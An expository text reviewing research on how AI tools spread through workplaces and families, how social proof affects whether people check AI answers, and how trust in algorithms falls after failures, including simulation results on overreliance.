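Some researchers have looked for signs of imitation in how the number of users grows over time. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, drew on a literature of more than 3,000 studies of how new practices spread. In most of them, the share of people who had adopted the practice grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-shaped curve. Henrich argued that people must have mainly copied one another, because learning from one's own trials produces a different curve.

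In his model of individual learning, everyone regularly gets a noisy piece of evidence about whether a new practice beats the old one. They change what they do only if the evidence is clear enough. If a share *a* of people get clear evidence for the new practice and a share *b* get clear evidence against it, the share of users goes from *p* to

*p*′ = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*

Growth is fastest at the very start, when nobody has switched yet, and slows from then on. In Henrich's model of copying, the share of users becomes

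*p*′ = *p* + *Bp*(1 − *p*)

where *B* is how strongly the new practice attracts people who meet someone using it. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, peaks when half the group has adopted, and slows again as non-users run out.

Most people presumably learn in both ways. If they use each equally often, the combined model produces an S-curve only when *B* is greater than *a* + *b*, the share of people whose own evidence is decisive in each period. For example, if trials were decisive for 10% of analysts each month, *B* would have to be above 0.1.

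Henrich's main example is hybrid corn, which took nine years to reach 20% of farmers in two Iowa communities and only six more to reach 99%. He suggests that the start was slow because a little conformity holds back rare practices.

But an S-curve can also appear when nobody copies. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, showed that typical adoption curves also fit a model in which people have different thresholds for adopting something. The geographic pattern of a practice's spread was just as ambiguous. They concluded that researchers need other information about the setting to tell how much social learning matters.

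Henrich wrote that his result still held when some people were more innovative than others. However, the practice in his model stays equally good throughout. If a product keeps improving or getting cheaper, it becomes good or cheap enough for more and more people, and the number of users can follow an S-curve without any copying. AI tools have improved quickly while people were deciding whether to use them, so Henrich's argument fits them particularly poorly.

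The table compares three imaginary firms. In the first, 10% of the remaining non-users learn from their own trials each month that the chatbot is worth using. In the second, 1% of people use it at first and everyone else copies with *B* = 0.5. In the third, the chatbot improves steadily and people start using it once it is good enough for them. This happens after 10.5 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 months.

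| Month | Own trials | Copying | Different thresholds, no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 41% | 44% |
| 15 | 79% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The number of users would not be enough to tell the second firm from the third. Even if the curve showed that people were copying, it would not show which kind of copying, because *B* combines the effects of prestige, success and the practice's own appeal.

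Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, proposed more precise tests and compared three ways a practice might spread. With contagion, people adopt it after contact with a user, perhaps because they hadn't heard of it before. With social thresholds, they adopt it once enough others have, regardless of how well it has worked. With social learning, they adopt it once they have seen enough evidence from earlier users that it is worthwhile.

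Young worked out which adoption patterns each process can't produce, even when people differ in almost any way. Under contagion, adoption can't speed up once half the group has adopted. If use of a chatbot rose from 50% to 58% in one month and to 68% in the next, contagion alone couldn't explain it, but thresholds or social learning could. He also showed that if people differ only in how long they delay, growth in adoption slows from the start. This supports Henrich's point as long as the product doesn't change.

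Thresholds can also make growth stop early. Suppose 10 of 100 analysts would use the chatbot even if nobody else did, 10 more would join once 10% use it, and the other 80 would join only once 25% do. Use then levels off at 20%. If five of those 80 were willing to start at 20%, everyone would end up using it. Two offices with almost identical staff could therefore seem to have very different opinions of the chatbot.

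Young says his tests cannot replace good data on individuals. An S-curve that passes the contagion test can look almost the same on a graph as one that fails it, so the tests need very detailed records. His models also assume that people meet at random and that the innovation stays the same. A burst of growth in chatbot use after the halfway point might just mean that a better version had come out.

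### Who tries a new tool at Microsoft

The most detailed data on individuals come from Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill and colleagues tracked the spread of GitHub Copilot CLI, a tool that lets programmers give tasks to AI agents by typing commands. They used company records to see which engineers tried it between 5 January and 29 April 2026, and in which week. They excluded engineers who had already used Copilot CLI or had access to a rival tool, Claude Code, so that everyone in the sample faced a similar decision.

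For each engineer and week, the researchers counted how many coworkers had used the tool in the previous two weeks. They looked separately at people who regularly exchanged code reviews with the engineer, people who worked under the same manager's manager, and the engineer's own manager. They also recorded whether those who tried the tool kept using it, defined as using it on at least five of the first 14 days.

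The table compares engineers whose coworkers used the tool with engineers whose coworkers didn't. The third column converts the odds of first use into a weekly chance, assuming a 2% chance for engineers whose coworkers didn't use it.

| Coworkers who had used the tool | Change in odds of first use | Weekly chance of first use, if otherwise 2% | Change in odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of peers under the same senior manager | +216% | 6.1% | +66% |
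| At least a quarter of code-review partners | +54% | 3.0% | A similar rise |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | 3.6% | +22% |

A 216% increase in the odds of trying the tool is close to a 216% increase in the chance only when the chance is small. It would raise a 2% chance to 6.1%, but a 50% chance to only 76%. Small weekly differences add up. Over 16 weeks, 28% of engineers would try the tool at a steady weekly chance of 2%, compared with 63% at 6.1%.

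The researchers compared engineers in the same broad division during the same week. They controlled for seniority, years at the company, how much code each engineer had been writing and how often each had used an earlier version of Copilot in their code editor. These controls account for many explanations other than copying, such as a company-wide announcement or a division full of AI enthusiasts. But the study is observational, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they can't separate peer influence from homophily. Engineers under one senior manager may share a project that suits the tool, or a boss who keeps telling them to try it.

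An engineer's first use of the tool was much less closely linked to use by code reviewers than to use by people under the same senior manager. This makes a shared boss or project seem important, because code reviewers look closely at one another's work and should have plenty of chances to copy. Perhaps engineers learn about tools in team meetings and chat channels that don't include reviewers from other teams. The company's records also show who used the tool but not who saw them using it, and people sometimes hide their use of AI.

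Use of the tool by managers and by peers under the same senior manager was linked less strongly to whether engineers kept using it than to whether they first tried it. People may try a tool because of their coworkers, then decide whether to keep it based on their own results. The same pattern would also appear if managers told everyone to try the tool and then lost interest. Engineers who had used the earlier Copilot on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had never used Copilot, but lower odds of continuing to use it.

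Another workplace study found much less sign of influence among coworkers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to about half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random. The share of a worker's coworkers who had access added almost nothing to predictions of how many weeks the worker used it. Having the typical 12% of coworkers with access, rather than none, was associated with an increase of at most 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks with any use, which averaged 41%.

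The worker's firm mattered far more, and alone explained about a quarter of the variation. Workers at one firm used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average, compared with 75% at another. Training or management could explain this, although Dillon and colleagues couldn't measure either. The trial doesn't directly contradict the Microsoft study, because the typical worker had only one close coworker with access, and some of those coworkers may hardly have used it, so there wasn't much to copy. More than 90% of workers with access tried Copilot at least once, so they differed mainly in how much they used it. At Microsoft, the amount of use was also less strongly linked to coworkers than trying the tool was. Still, the trial suggests that when whole firms adopt AI at different rates, researchers should suspect management before imitation.

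### Parents who pay to keep up

An experiment can control for homophily by changing only what people believe others are doing. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, PNAS, 2026; working paper, 2025) reports such an experiment with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

In the two main experiments, parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They gave four prices, one each for the cases where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. For one parent in 100, the researchers then drew a random sum of money. The parent received the subscription if their price was higher than that sum, or the money if it wasn't. Parents therefore did best by stating the most they would really pay.

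In the first experiment, the average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. An increase in use from 20% to 80% corresponds to a price rise of about $11, or more than 60%.

The researchers also told some parents about a study in which high-school students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20% worse on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without AI. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on reasoning, and their support for a world in which no student used AI was 57%, compared with 44% among other parents. Yet they would pay only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All parents in this experiment had read that AI improves students' writing while they are using it. The second experiment left this message out, and the warning reduced demand somewhat more, though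 the effect was still small.

A parent can reasonably want a ban and still pay for a subscription if children compete. Suppose a parent values their child getting ahead of classmates at 2 points, falling behind them at −4, and the skills lost by using AI at −3. If no other child uses AI, a parent who buys it gains 2 points and loses 3, so they are better off without it. Once every other child uses it, buying it loses 3 points but avoids losing 4, so the parent is better off buying. But when all the children use AI, nobody gets ahead and every family is 3 points worse off than if none did, so the same parent also has reason to vote for the ban.

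Among 458 parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common explanation, given by 20%, was that the child would otherwise fall behind. In a smaller third experiment, most parents said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI tools if no other children in the class did.

Parents could instead have been learning from one another, taking widespread use of AI among teenagers as a sign that it was better than they had thought. To test this, the researchers told 674 American parents that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Both figures were true of some sample from earlier surveys. If parents were treating popularity as a sign of quality, those given the higher figure should have rated the AI product more highly and been less keen to ban it, but the figure had no clear effect on either.

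This is good evidence that most of the effect came from pressure to keep up, but it doesn't rule out some learning. The two groups' estimates of how many teenagers used AI differed by only 15 percentage points. Based on the first experiment, a gap of that size would have raised the price parents were willing to pay by about $2.75, so any effect on perceived quality would probably also have been small. The results are consistent with an increase in perceived quality of up to about half a point on a ten-point scale.

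The 60% increase may also be too high. Parents saw the four scenarios together, which could have encouraged them to give a higher price for each one. Bursztyn and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because support for a ban didn't change with the number of users. But each parent saw only one number in that test, so it doesn't show how parents respond to four at once. Only half of the people who took a comprehension test on the pricing rules passed and could continue.

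### Popularity as advice

Other experiments come closer to testing whether people learn from others, because participants had nothing to lose if others did better. Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, paid people to solve timed mazes and let them buy help from an algorithm that sometimes made mistakes. Being told how many others had used the algorithm affected people's decisions to buy more than being told how accurate it was. This comparison depends on the figures people saw, since a very high rate of use could easily outweigh a mediocre rate of accuracy.

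People who used the algorithm after hearing about other users paid more attention to the mazes and performed better than those who adopted it without any information. Following others therefore doesn't have to make people careless, at least on a short task with money at stake.

Judek (2023), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, gave all 254 participants the same information about accuracy and varied only what they heard about other users. Participants could earn a bonus from their own forecasts of a share price or from an algorithm's. Some learned that few earlier participants (36%) had chosen the algorithm, and 52% of this group chose it. Others learned that most (71%) had chosen it, and 65% of this group did too. A 35-point difference in earlier use therefore raised the share choosing the algorithm by 13 points. The earlier participants were only a few people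 from a pilot survey of 29, so the algorithm's popularity among them was weak evidence in its favor.

In Judek's experiment, following the majority paid off when most people had chosen the algorithm. The algorithm's forecasts were wrong by 9% on average, compared with 19% for people who relied on their own, and choosing it earned a bonus about 60% larger. But Judek could have used a poor algorithm instead. The result shows that popularity can increase reliance on an algorithm, but not that people can tell when a popular algorithm is worth using.

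Colleagues may offer better evidence when they have tested a tool themselves. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how many products to send to each store at a large fashion company, identified as Tapestry in Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of their decisions, the employees received suggestions from a simple formula based on the last three weeks' sales, and for the other half, from a machine-learning system whose workings they couldn't follow. They accepted more of the machine-learning system's suggestions and did their jobs better with it, even though the two tools performed similarly.

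The researchers then interviewed 14 people at the company to find out why. Employees thought they understood the simple formula and often overruled it, sometimes making up a story about why it was wrong. They couldn't do this with the machine-learning system, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing" the algorithm, after social proof, the extra appeal a behaviour gains when people see others doing it.

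The colleagues' involvement is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Everyone knew that colleagues had worked on the machine-learning system, so the experiment can't show how often employees would have accepted its suggestions otherwise. A colleague who has tested the system by comparing its suggestions with actual sales also knows something about its quality. The analyst can't assume the same of colleagues who merely use a tool and paste in its citations.

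### Safety in doing what others do

People may also follow others to avoid blame if something goes wrong. Bogard and Shu reported in 2022 that algorithm aversion could reverse when using an algorithm was the norm. In their experiments, people expected to regret a bad outcome more if they had gone against the usual way of making a decision.

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 British adults to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. In some versions of the story, the newcomer sees that colleagues or the boss usually ask an AI tool for help, and in others that they usually ask a senior analyst. The newcomer then asks one or the other, and the client complains about the report. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would regret the newcomer's decision.

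| What others usually do | Regret after using AI | Regret after asking the senior analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues ask the senior analyst | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Colleagues use AI | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| The boss asks the senior analyst | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| The boss uses AI | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Kornowicz and colleagues found that participants regretted using AI more than asking a senior analyst, regardless of what others did. Participants regretted using AI less when it was normal, but what was normal hardly affected their regret about asking the analyst. Unlike Bogard and Shu, Kornowicz and colleagues found that a norm of using AI reduced the aversion to it without reversing it. It made no clear difference whether colleagues or the boss set the example, although the researchers think the story may not have made the boss's higher status obvious enough.

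The participants didn't choose between the AI tool and the senior analyst, and nobody actually lost a client. The experiment therefore measured a feeling that could lead people to copy others, but not whether they did. If people do act on that feeling, an analyst who doubts the chatbot might still use it once everyone else does. This wouldn't help the client, but it would make an error look like bad luck instead of bad judgement.

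### Information, approval and competition

These experiments suggest three reasons why seeing others use AI might lead someone to use it too. Other people's choices can provide information about how good AI is. Copying them can win approval, or at least avoid blame. And when people compete, those who don't use AI may be at a greater disadvantage as more of their rivals use it. Only the first reason involves trust in the system, so the other two can increase reliance even among people who expect the system to fail.

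People's reasons for using AI also affect how they respond to bad news about it. Suppose a trade magazine reports that one in ten of the citations the analyst's chatbot gives is made up. If she uses it because its popularity convinced her it was accurate, she should start checking its citations or stop using it. If she uses it to fit in, she may carry on until her colleagues stop. If she uses it to keep up with colleagues who finish their reports sooner, she may also carry on, like the parents who kept their price almost the same after learning about the risks, and she might even support a rule requiring everyone to check.

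| Evidence | What researchers measured | Reason it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft engineers | First and continued use of an AI tool | Can't separate the three, or rule out shared work |
| Parents | Price they would pay for a subscription | Competition |
| Maze and share-price experiments | Choosing to use an algorithm | Information, though approval may play a part |
| Stories about a failed report | Imagined regret | Approval |
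| Product allocation at Tapestry | Accepting an algorithm's suggestions, and interviews | Information from colleagues who tested it |

The strongest evidence shows that other people's use of AI can lead someone to adopt it or pay more for it. There is much less evidence about whether that person's reliance is calibrated. The maze, share-price and allocation studies did measure performance, and people did well by using the algorithm in all three. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted the command-line tools got about 24% more code changes accepted into the company's products than they would have otherwise. But they acknowledge that this measure could miss quality problems, such as needlessly complex code.

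None of these studies tested whether people learn from others which AI answers to check.

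## How unchecked use can spread through a group

Researchers can use simulations to study how checking could disappear in an office. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, built a model of 400 simulated agents who each face 100 tasks. An agent can solve each task alone, accept an AI answer without checking it, or use the AI and check the answer. Agents learn how good the AI is as they go, and in some versions they also see what others do. The model can show that a few simple rules are enough to make checking disappear, but it can't show that people follow those rules.

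### An agent's three options

An AI answer scores 1 point if it is right, half a point if it is partly right and nothing if it is wrong. Let *C*, *P* and *W* be the probabilities that an agent gives to these outcomes. The agent's trust in the AI, *τ*, is the score it expects, which is *C* + ½*P*. The three options have these utilities:

*U*(alone) = *p* − *k*₁

*U*(accept) = *τ* − *k*₂

*U*(check) = *C* + ½*P*(1 + *m*) + *W* × *e* × *p* − *k*₂ − *k*₃

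Here *p* is the agent's chance of solving the task unaided, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ are the effort of working alone, using the AI and checking. Checking a partly right answer recovers a share *m* of the missing half point. Checking a wrong answer reveals the error with probability *e*, in which case the agent works alone instead.

Most of this cancels when we compare checking with accepting:

*U*(check) − *U*(accept) = ½*mP* + *epW* − *k*₃

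A check is worthwhile if the points it should recover exceed its cost, just as it was for the analyst's citations.

Agents usually pick the best option, but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*θU*), where *U* is the option's utility, and Biswas mostly sets *θ* to 10. An option whose utility is 0.1 higher than another's is then about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

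To model social proof, Biswas adds *s* × *π* to *U*(accept). Here *π* is the share of an agent's contacts who accepted an unchecked answer in the previous round, with influential contacts counting for more, and the constant *s* is the strength of social proof. If *s* is 0.3 and all of an agent's contacts skipped the check, accepting becomes as attractive as if trust had risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

The table applies this to the analyst, with made-up utilities of 0.40 for working alone, 0.45 for accepting and 0.47 for checking.

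| Colleagues who skip the check | She works alone | She accepts unchecked | She checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 35% | 43% |
| Half | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| All | 3% | 92% | 6% |

Checking is her most likely choice when nobody else skips it, but she rarely checks when everyone else skips it, even though she thinks no better of the chatbot and checking would still be worth the effort.

Agents also revise their beliefs, which work like a running tally of right, partly right and wrong answers. After a check, an agent adds the true result to its tally, even if the check failed to catch an error. This assumption favours agents who check. After accepting an answer unchecked, an agent adds an entry that counts for less and may be too favourable. Biswas limits the total weight of the tally so that new results always matter.

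Agents who don't check end up only slightly too trusting. With a poor AI, final trust was 0.534 among agents who hadn't observed its quality through checks and 0.497 among those who had. A survey of trust would hardly distinguish the two groups.

### Why sharing experience leaves average trust alone

Biswas first asks what happens if agents simply learn from one another, without social proof. One rule, which Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, has each person move part of the way towards a weighted average of everyone's trust:

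*τ*ᵢ′ = (1 − *λ*)*τ*ᵢ + *λ* Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*τ*ⱼ

Here *λ* is how far people move, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. The weights each person gives add up to 1. If the weights each person receives also add up to 1, average trust cannot change.

This follows from adding up everyone's new trust. In that sum, person *j*'s old trust has a weight of 1 − *λ* from *j*'s own first term, plus *λ* times the total weight that *j* receives. That total weight is 1, so everyone contributes exactly as much as before. Differences in trust tend to shrink, because an average is never more extreme than the values that go into it.

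Suppose three analysts have trust in AI of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each moves halfway toward the group's average. Their trust becomes 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45, and the average stays at 0.6. But if they move halfway toward a weighted average that gives the most trusting analyst a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, their trust becomes 0.81, 0.66 and 0.51, and the group's simple average rises to 0.66.

Unequal influence is less of a problem if agents share results instead of opinions. Average trust should then stay the same even if a few agents have most of the influence, because their results are, on average, no better or worse than anyone else's. This assumes that everyone uses the same AI for the same mix of tasks, and that influence is unrelated to how the results turned out.

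Biswas measures overreliance in simulations by counting 1 for each wrong answer that an agent accepts unchecked, ½ for each partly right one and 0 for everything else. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the average was 0.30–0.31 whether agents had random contacts or a few agents were highly connected. It also made no difference whether agents could tell when they were hearing from the same source twice.

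Influential agents did matter when they passed on opinions. Biswas compared networks in which the best-connected agents started out unusually trusting or unusually wary.

| What agents pass on | Best-connected agents | Final average trust | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | No different from others | 0.513 | 0.303 |
| Results | Very trusting | 0.516 | 0.313 |
| Opinions | No different from others | 0.530 | 0.299 |
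| Opinions | Wary | 0.455 | 0.272 |

When trusting agents passed on opinions, average trust rose to 0.549, but this barely changed behaviour because most agents were already choosing to trust.

Offices probably often don't meet the conditions for a stable average. People in the experiments on prestige focused on one or two others. A partner who calls the chatbot reliable is passing on an opinion rather than a list of results. Colleagues also do different work, so their results may not apply to the analyst's client reports.

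### How checking disappears

Social proof had a much larger effect than shared experience. Biswas again used a poor AI and hard tasks, and raised *s* from 0 to 0.6. The share of tasks on which agents checked the AI's answer fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Most of this change occurred between *s* = 0 and *s* = 0.3, where agents checked only 4% of the time and overreliance was 0.49.

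The AI scored about half marks on these tasks, so agents who accepted every answer would have had an overreliance score of about 0.5. The group had therefore come close to accepting every answer, although neither the AI nor the agents' skills had got worse.

Like other measures that judge reliance answer by answer, these scores partly reflect bad luck. In an example from the paper, 80% of an AI's answers are right, 10% are partly right and 10% are wrong. Accepting them is the best policy, but an agent who does so still has an overreliance score of 0.15. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, the average utility agents lose by not choosing the best option.

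Overreliance also depends heavily on how hard the task is. Without social proof, it ranged from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest ones with a poor AI. A good AI reduced it to 0.16 on the hardest tasks.

### When a group can tip

To find out whether checking could collapse suddenly, Biswas reduced the model to two options, skipping the check and being careful. Let *u* be the share of people who skip the check and *c* the advantage of being careful before social proof. The group settles where

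*u* = *σ*(*θ*(*su* − *c*)),

with *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)). This is the Fermi rule again, with social proof as part of the payoff.

If we plot the right-hand side against *u*, we get an S-shaped curve, and the group can settle wherever this curve crosses the diagonal, where both sides are equal. The curve's steepest possible slope is *θs* ÷ 4. If *θs* is less than 4, the curve is always flatter than the diagonal, so they cross only once. If *θs* is more than 4, part of the curve is steeper than the diagonal, and they can cross three times. The outer two crossings are then stable, and the middle one is a tipping point between them.

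The table shows where the group settles when *θ* = 10.

| Advantage of being careful (*c*) | No social proof | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% skip the check | 80% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 20% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 6% | 7% or 93% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the share of people who skip the check falls to 7% if it starts at 45%, but rises to 93% if it starts at 55%. This tipping happens only when *c* is between about 0.26 and 0.34, so it requires a *θs* above 4, but that alone is not enough.

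A collapse of this kind is hard to undo. Suppose *c* slowly falls from 0.4, perhaps because clients complain less about errors. Unchecked use rises gradually to about 21%, then jumps to about 96% when *c* drops below 0.26. To bring checking back, *c* would have to rise above 0.34.

In the full simulation, checking faded smoothly as *s* rose, with no such jump. Groups ended up in the same state whether they started with high or low trust, even when Biswas raised *θ* to 30. Biswas attributes this to agents differing in skill, tasks differing in difficulty, and the advantage of being careful changing as agents learn. Some agents therefore give up checking much sooner than others, which makes the overall decline gradual.

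Checking can fall a long way even when it falls smoothly. At *s* = 0.3, *θs* is only 3, so tipping is impossible even in the simplified version, yet agents in the full simulation had almost stopped checking. Biswas adds that a real organisation would find a gradual decline harder to notice.

### Three remedies

Biswas then tested three ways to bring checking back, again with a poor AI, hard tasks and *s* = 0.3. The first made checking visible, so that seeing others check made it more attractive. The second weakened social proof for unchecked use by 40%. The third made checking take 75% less effort.

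| Change | Share of tasks on which agents check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Visible checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaker social proof | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | 12% | 0.24 |

Overreliance fell from 0.49 to zero when checking was visible, and to 0.39 when social proof was weaker. Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than only making checking easier.

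However, the three changes differed in strength. Biswas gave visible checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of unchecked use. At that strength, seeing all of one's contacts check adds as much utility as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

Visible checking needs this strength because hardly anyone is checking at first. When 4% of an agent's contacts check, a strength of 1.0 raises the agent's odds of checking by about 50%. More agents then check, which encourages still more. At a strength of 0.3, the same 4% raises the odds by only about 13%, and checking may stop spreading. In the two-option version, if 96% of people skip the check at the start, visible checking lowers that share to only about 95% at a strength of 0.3, but almost to zero at 1.0. Biswas likewise found only partial recovery at lower strengths. A firm can decide whether to show staff one another's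 checks, but it can't decide how much staff care about them.

A group that checks everything is also poorly calibrated. Checking everything makes sense when the AI is poor and the tasks are hard, which is the only setting in which Biswas tested these remedies. If the same social pressure led the analyst's office to verify every meeting summary, the office would spend ten minutes on each one to avoid an expected loss of one minute.

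Making checks easier could do little to offset social proof this strong. On a typical hard task, it reduced the effort of a check from 0.15 to about 0.04, while social proof added about 0.29 to the appeal of skipping the check. Even eliminating the effort would have removed only 0.15. But in Biswas's sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each parameter affects the results, the effort of checking mattered most in this setting. The low ranking of easier checks may therefore not hold if the reduction in effort is larger or social proof is weaker.

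The rise in regret from 0.22 to 0.24 is also misleading. Regret measures how far agents fall short of the best they could have done. Easier checks improve that best option, so agents who still don't check have more regret even though they are no worse off. Since more agents checked, and checking was easier, the group as a whole probably did better.

### How realistic the settings are

Biswas did not fit the model to data but compared its behavior with known patterns. In the model, trust falls when agents check a poor AI and rises when they use a good one. Biswas also counts the collapse of checking as a pattern the model reproduces, but this is the model's main prediction, and nobody has yet observed it in a group of AI users.

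Judek's share-price experiment gives a rough idea of how strong social proof might be. The effect of the algorithm's popularity on participants' choices corresponds to a *θs* of about 1.5. If people responded to colleagues' unchecked use in the same way, *s* would be about 0.15 in Biswas's model, and unchecked use in the first row of the tipping table would rise from 27% to about 40%. This would be a serious problem for client reports, but not a collapse. Social proof could be stronger among colleagues than among strangers in an online experiment, or weaker when a false citation could lose someone a client.

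The quality of the AI stays fixed in the model, so agents have plenty of time to learn how good it is. No newcomers arrive, and contacts are fixed, so a careful agent can't seek out other careful agents. Agents can also see who has accepted an answer without checking it, whereas office workers often see only the finished report.

Agents in the model respond to seeing others, but they don't change their behaviour when others can see them. To test the effect of being observed, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. Some were told that a human-resources evaluator would see how often they changed their answers to match the AI's. These workers changed their answers to match in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% among workers whose use of the AI stayed private. They were also less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%), because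 the recommendations were good and the observed workers were no better at choosing which ones to follow.

The workers were right to expect a penalty. When Almog rehired some of them to evaluate others, they marked a person down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate workers. In an earlier online experiment (Almog, 2025), people used AI advice less when others could see them, even with no money at stake.

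A dashboard of colleagues' AI use could therefore encourage people to use AI by making it feel normal, or put them off because they know others are watching. However, evaluators aren't colleagues, and the freelancers were deciding whether to follow the AI rather than whether to check it.

### Do people check more when others do?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people check AI answers more after seeing how often their peers do. Kornowicz and colleagues' story was about whether to use AI, not whether to check it. They do cite research in which new employees sometimes conformed more to lower-ranking colleagues than to higher-ranking ones, so a firm might set a better example by showing ordinary analysts checking AI answers than by showing partners doing so.

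The closest evidence comes from *Trust calibration and perceived developmental gains in university students' collaboration* (Bu and Li, 2026), a study that began with interviews of 38 Chinese undergraduates about how they use AI. One said that when classmates compare AI's answers with papers or notes, "it feels normal that I should check it too". Biswas's remedy depends on this effect. In a follow-up survey of 642 students, those who reported more support in using AI also reported judging more carefully when to trust it and checking it more actively. But the measure of support combined classmates' example with teachers' guidance and university rules, and students who check a lot may simply notice such support more.

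A teacher's example is easier to arrange, but its effects have so far been just as hard to evaluate. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell et al., 2026) describes nine short demonstrations at Boston University of how to delegate work to AI and evaluate the results. Only one of the course's three sections, taught by the lead researcher, received them. The university didn't assign students to sections at random, and only 105 of the 196 students agreed to take part, so the researchers don't attribute differences between the sections to the demonstrations.

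Other people's checks might also discourage checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found in a survey that one of the most common ways to check an AI answer was to see what other internet users had said. An analyst who sees that five colleagues always check may feel safe to skip her own check. That would be reasonable if they had checked the answer she was using, but each client report has its own citations. Biswas's model leaves out this effect because, in the model, other people's checking only makes checking more attractive.

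There is more evidence on making checks easier, and it gives some support to Biswas's doubts. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of chatbots that showed references alongside their answers. Even on ChatGPT, where people paid most attention to references, they hovered over them about 22% and clicked on them about 12% of the time. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on information search, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but overreliance persisted. Some fact-checked an answer by asking the chatbot that had given it. Neither result shows that social proof was the reason, since people may just have found the answers plausible.

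We do not yet know whether checking depends on trust as it does in the model. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbot users check out of routine, largely regardless of how much they trust the system. *Examining Computer-Science Students' Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* surveyed 294 computing students at a Chinese university. Those who thought they could do without checking reported doing less of it. Students who used AI for more kinds of work did not report checking any more or less than the others.

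*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies from real conversations, each responding to a chatbot answer that contained something to check. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. This is close to the 29% in the simulation without social proof, but it doesn't confirm the model. The 28.7% includes users who disputed an answer without asking for evidence, and it misses anyone who looked something up elsewhere without saying so. The records also don't show what the users had seen other people do.

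Making checks part of the job may work better than encouraging people to do them. In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, a study of secondary school students in science classes, students were much more likely to check AI output when the stakes were high or the task included checking. The study suggests having students document how they checked each claim. A consulting firm could do the same by attaching to each report a list of the citations someone had opened. The new analyst would then see her colleagues' checks next to their finished reports on the shared drive, and she would have to make her own list.

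## How trust in AI is lost and regained

A client may eventually find that an article cited in one of the analyst's reports doesn't exist. Her colleagues, who had been checking too little, could then overcorrect. They might stop using the chatbot even for meeting summaries, or give up other AI tools that had nothing to do with the error. Whether they start using them again may depend on what other people do in the meantime.

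### Distrust of systems that did not fail

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on how people judge one AI system after another has failed. In the first study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to miscalculate when doing the same job in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

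Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. The gap was just as large among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and other high-tech fields. In another study, scores on a 16-question test about AI were not clearly related to the size of the gap, but the gap was larger among people who were more uncomfortable with new technology.

Longoni and colleagues think the gap arises because people believe algorithms resemble one another more than humans do. When they told participants that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common, the second algorithm was rated 4.6 and the second person 4.5. Without that information, the ratings were 5.3 and 4.4. The information came close to telling participants not to generalise, but if they simply disliked algorithms, the gap should have remained. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final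 decision with the second algorithm's help.

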